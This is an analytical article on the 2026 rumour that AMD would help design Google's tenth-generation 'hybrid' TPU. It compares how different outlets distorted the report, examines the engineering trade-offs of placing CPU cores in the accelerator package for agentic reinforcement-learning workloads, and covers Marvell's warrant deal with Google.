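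That excerpt contained two other items, both bad for Broadcom. SemiAnalysis had lowered its 2026 estimate for Broadcom's packaged chips because production with CoWoS-S, a version of TSMC's side-by-side packaging, was difficult to expand. For 2027, it had lowered its estimate of TPU output again and expected more of the packaging capacity to go to Meta and OpenAI, which are also Broadcom customers.

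The newsletter's author, who runs an investment firm, found nothing in the excerpt that blamed AMD for either cut. The dates also make AMD an unlikely cause. Google's ninth-generation TPUs were not due to enter production until the second half of 2027, so a tenth-generation chip could hardly take orders from Broadcom in 2026 or 2027. But the three items appeared one after another, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that AMD was taking Broadcom's TPU business.

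Tom's Hardware published its article on Sunday 16 August, and Network World published Patrizio's on Tuesday. Patrizio attributed the story to "a number of industry reports". The links under those words go to the Tom's Hardware article and Sean's post, which both lead to the same note. A third link goes to a Seeking Alpha story about an analyst's reaction to the rumour.

The claims became more definite along the way:

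| Question | SemiAnalysis's note | Tom's Hardware's article | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AMD involved? | Market chatter suggests it | Google "has teamed up with AMD", according to the note | Google "taps" AMD, or is "partnering with" it |
| What would AMD do? | Not specified; its packaging and CPU IP are strengths | Probably not the standard v10t or v10i; perhaps CPU IP, programmable logic, interconnects or packaging | "Design next-generation TPU" |
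| Would the chip have CPU cores? | Google and its customers want them in TPUs | AMD's involvement could indicate a hybrid TPU | "Hybrid" TPU |

"Taps AMD to design" is the most misleading of these phrases because it implies that Google has chosen AMD to design the whole chip, which the article under that headline describes as unlikely.

### Errors in the retellings

Several later articles confused SemiAnalysis's claims with those of Tom's Hardware. For example, tbreak wrote that SemiAnalysis considered AMD unlikely to build the v10i or v10t, but that conclusion and the list of things AMD might supply instead came from Tom's Hardware. The mistake makes a journalist's deduction that AMD has a narrower role look like a finding from a firm with industry sources.

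tbreak also credits SemiAnalysis with the view that one CPU per accelerator is best in some cases. This isn't in the four sentences. It also isn't an argument for a hybrid chip, because a server can have one CPU per TPU without putting them in the same package.

Zhitong Finance's *Rumor has it that Google (GOOGL.US) will join hands with AMD (AMD.US)* (2026) omitted the original report's uncertainty. It reported that SemiAnalysis believes Google will use AMD to design the tenth-generation TPU and will draw on AMD's experience with CPUs, packaging and networking. The original passage mentions neither a decision by Google nor networking.

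Other outlets did not name SemiAnalysis as the source. TrendForce, for example, cited Tom's Hardware "citing analysts". It then warned that AMD could become a formidable rival to MediaTek, which would be true only if AMD took work that MediaTek might otherwise get.

*谷歌邀请AMD设计下一代TPU* ("Google invites AMD to design next-generation TPU", 超能网, 2026) also cites only Tom's Hardware, and it misstates two of that site's points. Tom's Hardware wrote that Google knows enough about accelerators not to need AMD for a conventional one, but 超能网 attributed that expertise to Broadcom. Tom's Hardware also wrote that AMD probably wouldn't implement the v10i, but 超能网 wrote instead that AMD doesn't much need Google's TPUs for inference.

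IT之家's *传闻谷歌找上 AMD，扩展 TPU v10 合作对象* (2026) was more careful. It described a leaked SemiAnalysis report and kept the words "market rumour". But it changed SoIC, the method of stacking dies, to SoC ("system on a chip"), which usually means a processor that combines many functions. Readers might think AMD's appeal was its experience designing such processors, when SemiAnalysis had singled out its experience in stacking.

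### Is AMD's role likely to be narrow?

Tom's Hardware reasoned that Google had developed nine generations of TPUs and hardly needed AMD for an ordinary one, so it probably wanted something only a CPU maker could provide.

The first step is weaker than it looks, because by the same reasoning Google would not have hired MediaTek. Google seems to have chosen MediaTek for its price and manufacturing capacity, not for knowledge Google lacked. It could hire AMD for similar reasons, although AMD needs much of its capacity at TSMC for its GPUs and server processors.

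There is also little that only AMD could supply. TSMC offers its SoIC die-stacking technology to other customers, and Broadcom stacks dies too. Broadcom and MediaTek both specialise in interconnects. AMD specialises in programmable logic, meaning circuits that a customer can reconfigure after manufacture, but SemiAnalysis didn't mention it, and it is unclear what it would do in this chip.

CPU cores are a better explanation, especially if Google wants x86 cores. Intel also makes those, but tbreak points out that the company has no data-centre chip comparable to AMD's MI300A.

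AMD's role is likely to be narrow if Google wants AMD's CPU cores. If Google mainly wants another supplier, AMD might work on much more of the chip, which might then have no CPU cores.

### What Network World added

Patrizio mainly added an argument about latency, the delay before data sent by one part of a system reaches another. Patrizio wrote that Google's current servers have a "considerable lag" between the CPU and the TPU because data must travel from one chip to another. Putting both in one package would shorten the distance and could greatly reduce the delay, though Patrizio said nobody outside the project knew by how much.

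Patrizio cites Google's technical article on TPU 8t and TPU 8i as evidence of the lag. But in their account of those chips, Gupta and Mugazambi describe a host bottleneck in preparing data. When a CPU can't prepare data fast enough, the TPU waits, and moving the same CPU a few centimetres closer wouldn't shorten that wait. Google's explanation therefore supports the claim that TPUs sometimes wait for CPUs, but not the claim that distance is the main reason.

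Patrizio has better grounds for saying that reinforcement learning often involves repeated exchanges between an accelerator and a CPU. Whether a shorter connection would save much time depends on how long each exchange takes compared with the work before and after it.

Patrizio also compares the hybrid TPU with ordinary PC processors, which have long included a GPU. Those GPUs are much weaker than separate graphics cards, so he wonders whether a TPU inside an AMD package would match a standalone one.

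The MI300A, in which AMD gave up some GPU power to make room for CPU cores, is a closer comparison than a PC processor with built-in graphics. A PC processor is mainly a CPU, and its small GPU shares ordinary memory and a limited power supply with it. SemiAnalysis described CPU cores in a TPU package, so the accelerator would presumably remain the largest part and keep its HBM, though the cores would take up some space and power.

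### Wedbush and the share prices

Matt Bryson, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush Securities, commented on the rumour without vouching for it. In the passage that Zhitong Finance translated, he wrote that it would be notable if Google had chosen AMD over Broadcom, Marvell or Intel. He thought the rumour alone showed the value of ASIC design skills and IP blocks, and that with hardware in short supply, one chip company could gain business without another losing it.

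According to Zhitong Finance's headline, Wedbush said the industry may "change dramatically", which is much stronger than anything in that passage. Seeking Alpha's story on the same comment used the phrase "could be significant", judging by Patrizio's link to it. Bryson's comment is an opinion about what the project would mean and adds no evidence that the project exists. Wedbush was already recommending AMD's shares before the rumour, with a target price of $600 (Garza, 2026, *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Shares Down 1.6%*).

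Investors seemed to react more strongly, at least at first. Ryder (2026), in *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Shares Down 5.9%*, reported that Broadcom fell from $417.82 to $392.99 on the Friday when the excerpt circulated. Daily H.E.A.T. put AMD's gain that day at 6.5%. AMD then fell on each of the next three trading days for which figures are available:

| Day | AMD's share price |
|---|---|
| Friday 14 August | Up 6.5% |
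| Monday 17 August | Down 1.6% |
| Tuesday 18 August, before the market opened | Down more than 3% |
| Wednesday 19 August | Down 3.7% |

Friday's share moves look like a bet that AMD would take business from Broadcom, but there were other reasons for them. Bank of America had published a warning about financing risks at Broadcom. The two cuts to Broadcom's estimates described in the excerpt were also bad news, and they concerned sales due much sooner than those of a tenth-generation TPU. AMD had just arranged to borrow $4.75 billion for its expansion in AI and data centres. Garza lists this borrowing as both good and bad news for AMD's shares, which shows that such explanations are weak evidence of why shares moved.

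By Monday, Tom's Hardware had brought the rumour to a much wider audience, yet AMD's stock lost about a quarter of Friday's gain, and trading volume was 44% below its usual level. On Wednesday, StockStory's *AMD and Intel Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026) attributed AMD's fall to a deal between Google and Marvell. Investors may have already priced in the AMD project on Friday, or they may not have cared much about it. Either way, they knew no more about the project than SemiAnalysis's readers did.

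The newsletter Daily H.E.A.T. gives the most careful account of the excerpt, although its author had a reason to play down AMD's threat to Broadcom. The author had decided not to buy AMD shares on the rumour and was considering Broadcom shares instead.

### How far to trust the note

The articles all rely on SemiAnalysis, so their number adds nothing to the evidence. The report's credibility depends on how SemiAnalysis heard the chatter and how often it is right about such things.

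SemiAnalysis has a good record on TPU orders, by its own account. In November 2025, it wrote that it had told clients about very large increases in Google's TPU orders that August, well before most investors expected them. In the same article, it wrote that Google was selling TPUs to outside companies. A year later, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, wrote that Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all become TPU customers, and that SemiAnalysis had been "proven right over and over again".

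SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has a reason to advertise its successes. Some of its evidence is also weak. For OpenAI, Shan and colleagues link to a job advertisement for a TPU compiler engineer, which suggests that OpenAI uses TPUs or intends to but doesn't show how many it has bought.

Orders are also easier to track than design work. A company that wants a million chips has to reserve factory capacity, packaging and memory, so many suppliers will notice, while far fewer people need to know about an early design project. SemiAnalysis does follow the tenth generation, since in September it advertised v10 estimates as part of its client model. But it gave clients numbers for Broadcom's output and only chatter about AMD, so its record on orders isn't a reason to be much more confident about AMD than SemiAnalysis was.

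The early reports about MediaTek may be a better guide. They were almost certainly right that MediaTek had become a TPU partner but probably wrong about the generation, and later reports disagreed about which chip it had worked on. If the AMD rumour is similar, AMD's involvement is the part most likely to be right, while the generation and type of chip could easily be wrong.

The project also fits what else is known about the two companies. Google had been adding design partners and was reportedly planning a CPU die for Triggerfish, and AMD had built the MI300A. Patrizio notes that AMD had recently agreed to combine its processors and GPUs with technology from the AI chip company Cerebras, so it was willing to work with other companies' accelerators.

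Some facts fit the report less well. Google has its own Axion CPUs, so it is less obvious why it would need AMD's. AMD's chief executive also said in February that the company was not doing full ASICs, although that wouldn't rule out a smaller role in one.

A good fit is only limited support, because anyone who had read about Triggerfish and knew about the MI300A could have guessed that Google might turn to AMD. Such a guess can become market chatter if enough people repeat it. The fit would be stronger evidence if SemiAnalysis had reported a detail that outsiders couldn't have guessed, such as a codename or a production date.

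Neither AMD nor Google had commented by 17 August, according to tbreak. Their silence means little, because chip companies rarely discuss customers' unannounced products. TrendForce points out that MediaTek has never officially confirmed its work on TPUs.

The passage leaves out most of what an engineer or an investor would want to know:

- **The type of CPU.** SemiAnalysis wrote only "CPU IP" and didn't specify x86 cores.
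- **The number of cores.** This would help to show whether they are meant for managing the TPU or for running RL environments.
- **AMD's share of the work.** This would largely determine how much AMD earns from each chip.
- **The schedule.** If the tenth generation follows the ninth by about a year, production would start in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.
- **The contract.** SemiAnalysis gave no price or volume, and didn't say whether the companies had signed anything. "Working with AMD" could describe a firm order, but also a feasibility study that Google later abandons.

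## What CPU cores inside the package could and could not speed up

Putting the CPU inside the TPU's package instead of connecting it by cable would save about a thousandth of a second in a typical coding rollout, which lasts several minutes. It could save far more when tens of gigabytes have to move between the TPU's memory and the CPU's. The value of a hybrid TPU therefore depends on how much data passes between the two processors, and how often.

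### Three places for the CPU

In Ironwood systems, a PCIe cable connects the CPU to the TPUs. Nvidia's Grace Hopper puts a 72-core Arm CPU (Grace) beside a GPU (Hopper) and connects them with a fast, Nvidia-designed link. In AMD's MI300A, the CPU dies are inside the accelerator's package and share its memory.

| | PCIe, fifth generation | Grace Hopper's link | Inside the package (MI300A) |
|---|---|---|---|
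| Bandwidth | 63 GB/s each way | 450 GB/s each way | Up to 3,600 GB/s from the GPU to the shared memory, 208 GB/s from the CPU |
| Latency | Roughly 1,000 nanoseconds | Lower than PCIe | About 240 nanoseconds from the CPU to memory, 333 to 350 from the GPU |
| Energy per bit | More than 6.5 picojoules | 1.3 picojoules | About 0.4 picojoules |

The Grace Hopper figures come from Nvidia's *NVIDIA Grace Hopper Superchip Architecture In-Depth*. The PCIe energy figure is derived from Nvidia's statement in the same document that Grace Hopper's link is more than five times as energy-efficient as PCIe. The PCIe latency is a rule of thumb for a round trip, and software usually adds to it. The MI300A's speeds and latencies are measurements from *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs*. Its energy figure comes from AMD and applies to the links between the input/output dies.

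Real transfers come fairly close to Grace Hopper's rated speed. In *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (2024), Khalilov, Fusco and colleagues measured 374 GB/s from the GPU's memory to the CPU's and 420 GB/s back. *Pie* (2024) reports almost the same speeds, but only transfers larger than 16 MB got close to them. Nvidia's data sheet for its newer CPU, Vera, lists a link of up to 1.8 TB/s to Rubin GPUs, which is presumably the total for both directions, or 900 GB/s each way.

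A fully loaded PCIe link uses only 3 or 4 watts, so a more efficient link would save very little at that speed. At 3,600 GB/s, a link would use about 190 watts at PCIe's energy per bit and about 12 watts at the in-package figure. The energy savings from short connections matter mainly because they make very high speeds practical.

### A coding rollout

In *TripleKV*, Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues (2026) measured agents that searched the web, analysed data and wrote code. Each turn typically added 1,000 to 2,500 tokens to the conversation, which is only 4 to 10 kilobytes at about four characters of English text per token. The median time for a tool call varied by type of task and was up to 10 seconds.

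Suppose a coding rollout has 50 turns. In each turn, the model generates text for 5 seconds, the CPU runs tests for 3 seconds, and 10 kilobytes cross the link. The whole rollout takes 400 seconds. At PCIe speed, 10 kilobytes take less than a millionth of a second to transfer, so nearly all of the link's delay is latency. If that latency is 20 microseconds per turn, including software, it adds up to one millisecond over the rollout.

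| Change | Time saved out of 400 seconds |
|---|---|
| Move the CPU from a PCIe link into the package | At most 0.001 seconds |
| Move it from a separate CPU cluster into the package | About 1 second |
| Make the CPU 10% faster | 14 seconds |
| Make the CPU 80% faster | 67 seconds |
| Make text generation 10% faster | 23 seconds |

The second row uses the 0.02 seconds per call that Gao and colleagues measured between a separate CPU cluster and the model. The 80% is Nvidia's best figure for Vera against leading x86 processors on sandbox work, so it is probably optimistic. But even a 10% faster CPU saves far more time than a closer one. Extra cores would too if the sandboxes were waiting for them, since a half-second wait per turn adds 25 seconds to each rollout.

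Putting the CPU in the package may greatly reduce the delay between the two chips, as Patrizio says, but in this kind of work that delay is only a millisecond.

The exchange matters more when turns are very short. A 20-microsecond exchange is 10% of a turn only if the rest of the turn takes 180 microseconds, and large language models are much slower than that. TPU 8i reads its HBM at about 8,600 GB/s, so a model that reads 50 GB of weights for each token needs about 6 milliseconds per token. Splitting the model across several chips might reduce this to one millisecond. The exchange would then take 2% as long as generating one token, and most turns contain hundreds of tokens.

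Small neural networks that control robots or play simple games can respond much faster. If the network takes 50 microseconds, the simulator 10, and the exchange between them 20, each step takes 80 microseconds. Cutting the exchange to one microsecond would make the loop about 1.3 times as fast. The gain would often be smaller in practice because the accelerator can work on other games while it waits, as in DeepMind's Sebulba.

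### Moving saved state

Language models have much more data to move when they pause, because each conversation has its own KV cache, which stores earlier results so the model doesn't have to reprocess the conversation. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Jaiswal and colleagues put the cache at 96 KiB per token, or 4.6 GiB for a conversation of 50,000 tokens. With the model loaded, their H100 GPU had room for only about six such conversations.

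While a tool runs, the conversation's cache takes up HBM that other rollouts could use. The server can delete the cache and recompute it later, or move it to the CPU's memory and bring it back, which is called offloading. *Idleness is Relative* (2026) explains that offloading suits agents because the work of recomputing the cache grows with the square of the conversation's length, while the work of moving it grows only in proportion to the length. Recomputing a long conversation's cache therefore takes several times as much work as reloading it.

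Suppose a server moves 40 GB of KV cache, or about eight of these conversations, to CPU memory when their tools start, and back when they finish:

| Connection | Seconds out | Seconds back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe, fifth generation (63 GB/s) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.27 |
| PCIe, sixth generation (126 GB/s) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Grace Hopper, measured speeds | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Vera and Rubin, rated speed | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
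| MI300A, CPU and GPU share the data | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The MI300A's zero is misleading because the cache stays in the HBM that both processors share, so no HBM is freed. The MI300A has no separate CPU memory to hold the overflow. A hybrid TPU would also need ordinary memory outside the package, and the connection to that memory would limit the speed. Grace's memory, for example, delivers about 500 GB/s.

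The other times can also be shortened. Adding to a conversation doesn't change the cache for earlier tokens, so a server that keeps a copy in CPU memory only has to send out the cache for the new tokens. With 1,000 to 2,500 new tokens in a conversation of 50,000, that is 2% to 5% of the data. The transfer out then takes almost no time, and the total over fifth-generation PCIe falls to about two-thirds of a second.

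Much of the remaining time can overlap with other work. If the tool runs for 10 seconds, even the slowest link in the table can move the cache out and back in that time, while the accelerator works on other rollouts. The link delays a rollout only if the cache comes back late.

A faster link is more useful when tool calls are short. *Idleness is Relative* found that the gaps during tool calls range from milliseconds, for reading a file, to minutes. Moving one 50,000-token cache out of HBM and back takes about 0.16 seconds over PCIe and 0.025 seconds on Grace Hopper. A server with the faster link could therefore free HBM during a gap of a tenth of a second, which is too short for the round trip over PCIe.

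Heavy traffic is another reason for a fast link. If an accelerator handles 64 rollouts with eight-second turns, eight of them resume every second. Reloading a 50,000-token cache for each takes 39 GB/s, or 62% of what PCIe can carry. At 100,000 tokens, a length that some of Jaiswal and colleagues' agents reached, it takes 79 GB/s, which is more than PCIe can carry but less than 20% of the capacity of Grace Hopper's link.

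But the server might run out of CPU memory before the link was full. Those 64 caches need 315 GB at 50,000 tokens and about 630 GB at 100,000. Ironwood's hosts have 240 GB per TPU, and TPU 8i's hosts probably have at most 384 GB. *EfficientAgent* (2026) reports a test with coding agents in which CPU memory was too small. Newer data pushed out 79.2% of the saved pieces before the agents needed them again, so the GPUs had to recompute them.

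Jaiswal and colleagues dealt with a similar shortage by using a solid-state drive (SSD) as a third level of storage. Their drive read at 2 to 5 GB/s, so reading 40 GB would take 8 to 20 seconds. They predicted when each tool call would finish and fetched the cache into CPU memory beforehand. The share of requests that had to wait for the drive fell from 45–76% to under 10%. They chose not to prefetch the data into the GPU's memory, because reserving scarce HBM made other requests wait. In their system, having enough CPU memory and filling it at the right time mattered more than a faster link to the GPU.

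Poor software can also cancel out the benefit of a fast connection. On Grace Hopper, Khalilov and colleagues found that one standard copy command moved ordinary program data from HBM to CPU memory at only 7 GB/s, slower than PCIe. On the MI300A, older programs that still copy data between "CPU memory" and "GPU memory" do so at 58 GB/s by default, even though the two are the same memory. Google writes most of its own TPU software, so it could avoid these problems more easily than a company that sells chips to many customers.

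### Which work would benefit

| Work | Benefit of CPU cores in the package | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Fast simulators with small neural networks | Potentially large | Low latency |
| Choosing what the TPU runs between very short steps | A few per cent at most | Low latency, or planning ahead |
| Calculations in which CPU and TPU work on the same data | Large if they exchange a lot | Shared memory |
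| Moving KV caches | Large compared with PCIe, small compared with a Vera-style link | Bandwidth and a large CPU memory |
| Preparing training data | Small | Faster or more cores |
| Code sandboxes, compilers and browsers | Almost none | More cores and memory |

Tests on the MI300A show that the speedup from sharing memory depends on the program. *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs* describes six programs rewritten to use the chip's shared memory. A program for training a neural network finished 19% sooner because it no longer had to copy data back and forth. An image-processing program's calculation phase became 86% shorter, but its total time hardly changed because it spent most of that time reading and writing files. A compiler in a sandbox is more like the second program, since it spends its time on files and its own calculations rather than on exchanging data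 with an accelerator.

### What the cores would cost

CPU cores take space and power that could go to the accelerator. In the MI300A, making room for 24 of them reduced the GPU's computing power by 25%. Vera uses 250 to 450 watts for 88 cores, or roughly 3 to 5 watts each. At that rate, the 23 cores in the earlier coding example would need about 65 to 120 watts. If the TPU package had the same 1,000-watt limit as a complete Grace Hopper, those cores would use 7% to 12% of it. Four small cores for managing the TPU would use at most 2%.

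Putting CPU cores in the package also fixes the ratio of cores to TPUs at manufacture. In the coding example, one accelerator needed 2 to 64 cores, depending on the assumptions. With 24 cores in the package, most would be idle in some jobs, while other jobs would still need separate CPU servers. The industry's estimates of the ratio are also changing quickly. *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs* (Thomas, 2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia who expects the number of accelerators per CPU to fall from 16 to 4 and eventually to 1. Even one CPU per accelerator would not necessarily favor putting them in the same package, because a modern server CPU has about 100 to 250 cores, far more than the MI300A has.

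Processors that share memory slow each other down when both use it heavily. In Khalilov and colleagues' test, which loaded Grace Hopper's link from both ends, the GPU wrote to its own HBM at 65% of the maximum speed and the CPU at 17%. On the MI300A, the slowdown depended on how often the processors changed the same data. When both kept updating the same thousand or so numbers, the CPU slowed to between 11% and 25% of its normal speed, and the GPU to as little as 79%. With a million numbers, they rarely updated the same one at once, and the GPU barely slowed.

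Sandboxes wouldn't normally share data with the model, so they would avoid most of these collisions. They also wouldn't take much memory bandwidth, because all of the MI300A's CPU cores together can use only about 4% of its peak, but they would take up a lot of HBM capacity.

Adding a CPU die also adds an assembly step that can fail. Suppose 95% of packages work without the CPU die, and attaching it succeeds 98% of the time. The yield then falls to 93.1%. If the other parts cost $10,000 per package, their cost per working package rises from $10,526 to $10,741, so Google pays $215 more before paying for the CPU die itself. If a separate server CPU is faulty, Google only has to replace that CPU.

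Finally, the CPU and TPU would have to follow one schedule. Google can now pair a new host CPU with an existing TPU, or keep an old host for another generation. In a hybrid, it would have to choose the CPU cores early in the design. AMD plans server processors with its Zen 7 cores for 2028, according to a headline in Tom's Hardware, and the tenth-generation TPU could begin production in the second half of that year at the earliest. If Google chose the current Zen 6 cores to reduce risk, its new TPU might launch with last-generation CPU cores.

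Google might also, for security reasons, not want sandboxes running code that a model has just written on a processor with direct access to the memory that holds the model's weights. Hardware can keep the code away from that memory, but a flaw in that protection would be more serious than if the sandbox were in another building.

### Separate racks of CPUs

The rival approach puts the CPUs in their own racks and connects them to the accelerators over a network. AMD announced such a design, Helion, on 12 October 2026. According to *AMD Helion brings agentic AI compute at rack scale* (Gibson, 2026), the CPU-only version has up to 32,768 cores for running agents and connects to separate hardware that runs the model.

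That number corresponds to 128 of AMD's 256-core "Venice" processors. In November, AMD's Lisa Su gave a higher maximum of 144 processors per rack, with nearly 74,000 threads (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*), which works out to 36,864 cores.

With a shared pool of 17 cores per TPU, as in the earlier example, a full installation of 9,216 Ironwood chips would need about 157,000 cores, which five Helion racks would provide at the October figure. Google could add a sixth rack if its models began using tools more, or use one of the racks for web search in a week when demand was low, without changing any TPUs.

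Nvidia sells its Vera CPU both connected directly to Rubin GPUs and in a rack of 256 CPUs with 22,528 cores and no GPUs. Nvidia says on its Vera CPU rack page that reinforcement learning can involve thousands to millions of parallel environments, often with one core dedicated to each. Although Nvidia has one of the fastest CPU-to-GPU links available, it still expects customers to need separate CPU racks for this work.

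Seven Vera racks would have enough cores for the Ironwood example, but memory could be a tighter limit. If each TPU's 64 sandboxes together reserved 512 GiB, as they would at Amazon's usual sandbox size, the installation would need about 5,000 TB. That would take 13 Vera racks with the maximum memory, or 25 with the 200 TB per rack that Nvidia recommends. Sharing unused memory would reduce the number of racks. Putting that much memory inside the TPU packages is not feasible.

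For the CPUs in these racks, Nvidia emphasises faster cores, which shorten each test run, while AMD emphasises having more cores, which lets more rollouts run at once. AMD says its processors provide more than twice as many cores per rack as Nvidia's Vera at the same power, according to NAND Research. The published maximums differ by only 1.5 to 1.6 times, so AMD's claim must depend on a particular power limit or a less dense Vera server.

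AMD also sells different CPUs for different jobs. Converge Digest lists a 96-core, high-frequency chip for managing GPUs and the 256-core chip for sandboxes. Customers can buy as many of each as they need, but the designer of a hybrid TPU would probably have to choose one type of core for both jobs.

The weakness of separate racks is the network. Analysts told Thomas that splitting agents from the accelerators could keep the accelerators busier, but that the extra network traffic may complicate installation and reduce the savings. AMD lists network bandwidth of up to 102 terabits a second for a Helion rack, but does not say how it calculated this figure. If about 1,900 TPUs shared one rack, each would get less than 7 GB/s. That is plenty for a few kilobytes of commands and test results, but moving 40 GB of KV cache at that rate would take about 6 seconds each way.

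### The best case for each design

The best case for a hybrid TPU is a small group of cores that manages the TPU and leaves the sandboxes to other servers. The cores would launch programs, decide which conversation runs next, score simple answers and move KV caches over a wide link to ordinary memory outside the package. If this kept three million TPUs busy for an extra 2% of the time, it would be worth as much as 60,000 more TPUs. A few cores would take only 1% or 2% of the package's power, so even small gains might justify them.

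A larger group of cores is harder to justify. It would have to make up for using 7% to 12% of the package's power, and it would spend most of its time running sandboxes that run just as well outside the package. The exceptions are fast simulators for robots and games, but Google can turn some of those into TPU programs or world models, which need few CPU cores.

On current evidence, separate CPU racks are better for the work that most coding agents do now. Compilers, browsers and test programs run for seconds and exchange kilobytes, so a delay of 0.02 seconds hardly matters. A shared pool of CPUs also needs fewer cores in total, has room for far more memory, and lets Google replace CPUs without replacing TPUs.

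Neither racks nor CPU cores in the package by themselves solve the problem of moving saved state. A link like Grace Hopper's between a TPU and a nearby host with plenty of memory would cut the round trip from 1.27 seconds to 0.2 without using any package space for CPU cores. Google could use Axion for that host. A hybrid TPU would therefore have to be better than an ordinary TPU with a fast link to its host, not just better than one connected over PCIe, as in today's systems.

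### x86 or Arm

The type of core would matter most for sandboxes, because an Arm CPU can run existing x86 software only if someone rebuilds it or the CPU translates it as it runs, which is slower. Rebuilding one program is often easy, but rebuilding the thousands of disk images in a large RL system is much more work. Some images may also contain old or closed-source components that nobody can rebuild.

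Tests may also behave differently on the rebuilt version. If a test fails because of the processor rather than the model's code, the model gets the wrong score and training discourages correct code. An RL team would have to recheck its tasks before moving them to Arm.

This is becoming less of a problem as more developers support Arm. Nvidia says Vera runs the major Linux distributions and Nvidia's complete software stack, and the first Vera systems went to Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle and SpaceXAI. A company creating new environments can also build them for Arm from the start. But Kovar reports that OpenAI chose AMD's x86 processors as hosts for its first custom accelerators, so x86 is still an option for new AI systems.

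Google has good reasons to prefer Arm. It has already adapted its TPU software to Axion, and if it put x86 cores in the package and kept Axion outside, it would have to maintain two versions of some programs for the same server. For a small controller that runs only Google's software, Arm would be simpler, and Google wouldn't need AMD's cores.

x86 makes more sense if the cores are supposed to run existing environments, although those environments gain the least from being in the package. The combination that would suit AMD best, a large number of x86 cores beside the TPU, is therefore also the one with the weakest technical case, unless Google has a kind of RL in mind that exchanges far more data than today's coding agents do.

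Neither SemiAnalysis nor Tom's Hardware reported which type of core Google would use. AMD's involvement makes x86 more likely, because all of AMD's current server CPUs are x86. But AMD also uses Arm cores in some embedded chips, and it could help package a TPU whose CPU cores came from Google.

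## From 18 August 2026: what more design partners mean for the chip supplier market

On 18 August 2026, the day Network World published its article about AMD, the chip company Marvell gave Google a warrant to buy up to 58,970,907 Marvell shares at a fixed price of $206.58 each. The warrant accompanied a signed agreement to develop custom chips for use with TPUs. Marvell disclosed both the next day, so in less than a week Marvell had been confirmed as a new Google partner and AMD was rumoured to be another.

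### What Marvell and Google signed

According to Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), the companies signed the agreement on 29 July. It covers five kinds of product that "attach to the TPU ecosystem":

- AI inference accelerators;
- storage controllers, which manage the data going to and from drives;
- network interface controllers, which connect a server to the data centre's network;
- memory interface controllers, which manage the connection to memory chips;
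- near-memory compute, which does calculations close to where the data is stored, so that less of it has to move.

The list matches earlier rumours well. In April, The Information reported talks about an inference TPU and a memory processing unit, and in June a thinly sourced story added a networking chip.

Google would pay Marvell about $12.2 billion for all the shares. Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google's TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* puts the shares at about 7% of the company. Google's right to buy them vests (takes effect) in stages. About 1.4 million shares vest during the first year. The other 57.6 million vest in 240 equal tranches, one for each $500 million that Marvell earns from custom products for Google by the end of Marvell's 2033 fiscal year.

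The $120 billion in many news reports is 240 times $500 million. It is the revenue at which the last shares vest, not a forecast or an order. Marvell's filing calls the purchases "discretionary", and Futurum notes that it discloses no minimum purchase or exclusivity. Google would have to spend an average of $4.6 billion a quarter for 26 quarters to reach the total. Marvell's revenue from all customers was $3.16 billion in the first of those quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Marvell Q3 Revenue Hits Record $3.16 Billion* (2026). TheStreet Pro's *Marvell Tie Up With Google Brings Big Potential* called it "presumptuous" to credit Marvell with the full $120 billion. Futurum expects little revenue from the deal before fiscal 2028, because custom chips take years to design.

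The warrant works like a discount that grows with Marvell's share price. Each tranche contains about 240,000 shares, and Google gains the difference between the market price and $206.58 on each share. Futurum calculated the two middle rows, and the other rows use the same method.

| Marvell's share price | Google's gain per tranche | Discount on $500 million of chips |
|---|---|---|
| $206.58 or less | Nothing | 0% |
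| $230, roughly the price after the announcement | $5.6 million | 1.1% |
| $329.88, the high in June | $29.6 million | 5.9% |
| $413.16, twice the price Google pays | $49.6 million | 9.9% |

Marvell issued the warrant to Google, which doesn't have to buy any shares or chips. Some articles reversed the two companies' roles. Hart's *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (2026) says Google issued the warrant to Marvell, and calls it a potential commitment of $12.2 billion. BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell gives Google option to buy US$12.2 billion stake* (2026), a Reuters story, reports the roles correctly.

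### A signed deal and a rumour

News reports often mentioned Marvell and AMD together, but the evidence for the two is very different:

| | Marvell | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Marvell's own filing | A leaked SemiAnalysis note about "market chatter" |
| Signed agreement | Yes, on 29 July 2026 | Unknown |
| Work | Five kinds of chip for use with TPUs | An unspecified part of a tenth-generation TPU |
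| Money | $120 billion in sales if every share vests | Unknown |
| Shares for Google | Up to 58,970,907 | None reported |

According to Marvell's filing, it signed its agreement with Google on 29 July and disclosed it on 19 August, after issuing the warrant. Google therefore had a large agreement with a new partner for three weeks before either company announced it. AMD could also have had an unannounced agreement with Google that August, so its silence was weak evidence against the rumour.

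The Marvell rumour came true, but this is also weak evidence for the AMD one, because The Information had two sources with knowledge of the Marvell talks, while SemiAnalysis claimed only to be repeating what people in the industry were saying.

### Who might lose orders

Before the market opened on 19 August, Marvell's shares rose more than 11% and Broadcom's fell more than 3%. Some investors evidently thought Marvell would take work from Broadcom. Barchart explains that Google's TPU 8i is an inference chip, so Marvell's inference accelerators might do a similar job and reduce Broadcom's share of the work.

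Cbonds published the opposite argument, that the deal should hurt MediaTek more because MediaTek had led the work on Google's inference chips and Broadcom the work on training chips. This popular account of who made which eighth-generation TPU is probably wrong. In November Kuo also described the inference chip, the 8i, as Broadcom's design and the training chip, the 8t, as MediaTek's. If Kuo is right, the same reasoning implies that Broadcom has more to lose.

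TrendForce reported in August that William Kerwin, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, saw the Marvell deal more as a sign of a growing TPU market than as a direct threat to Broadcom. Wedbush had similarly said of AMD that one chip company could gain business without another losing it. But Google was adding suppliers faster than Kerwin had expected, and Morningstar thought the business might be split more evenly, instead of Broadcom holding the majority share it had predicted.

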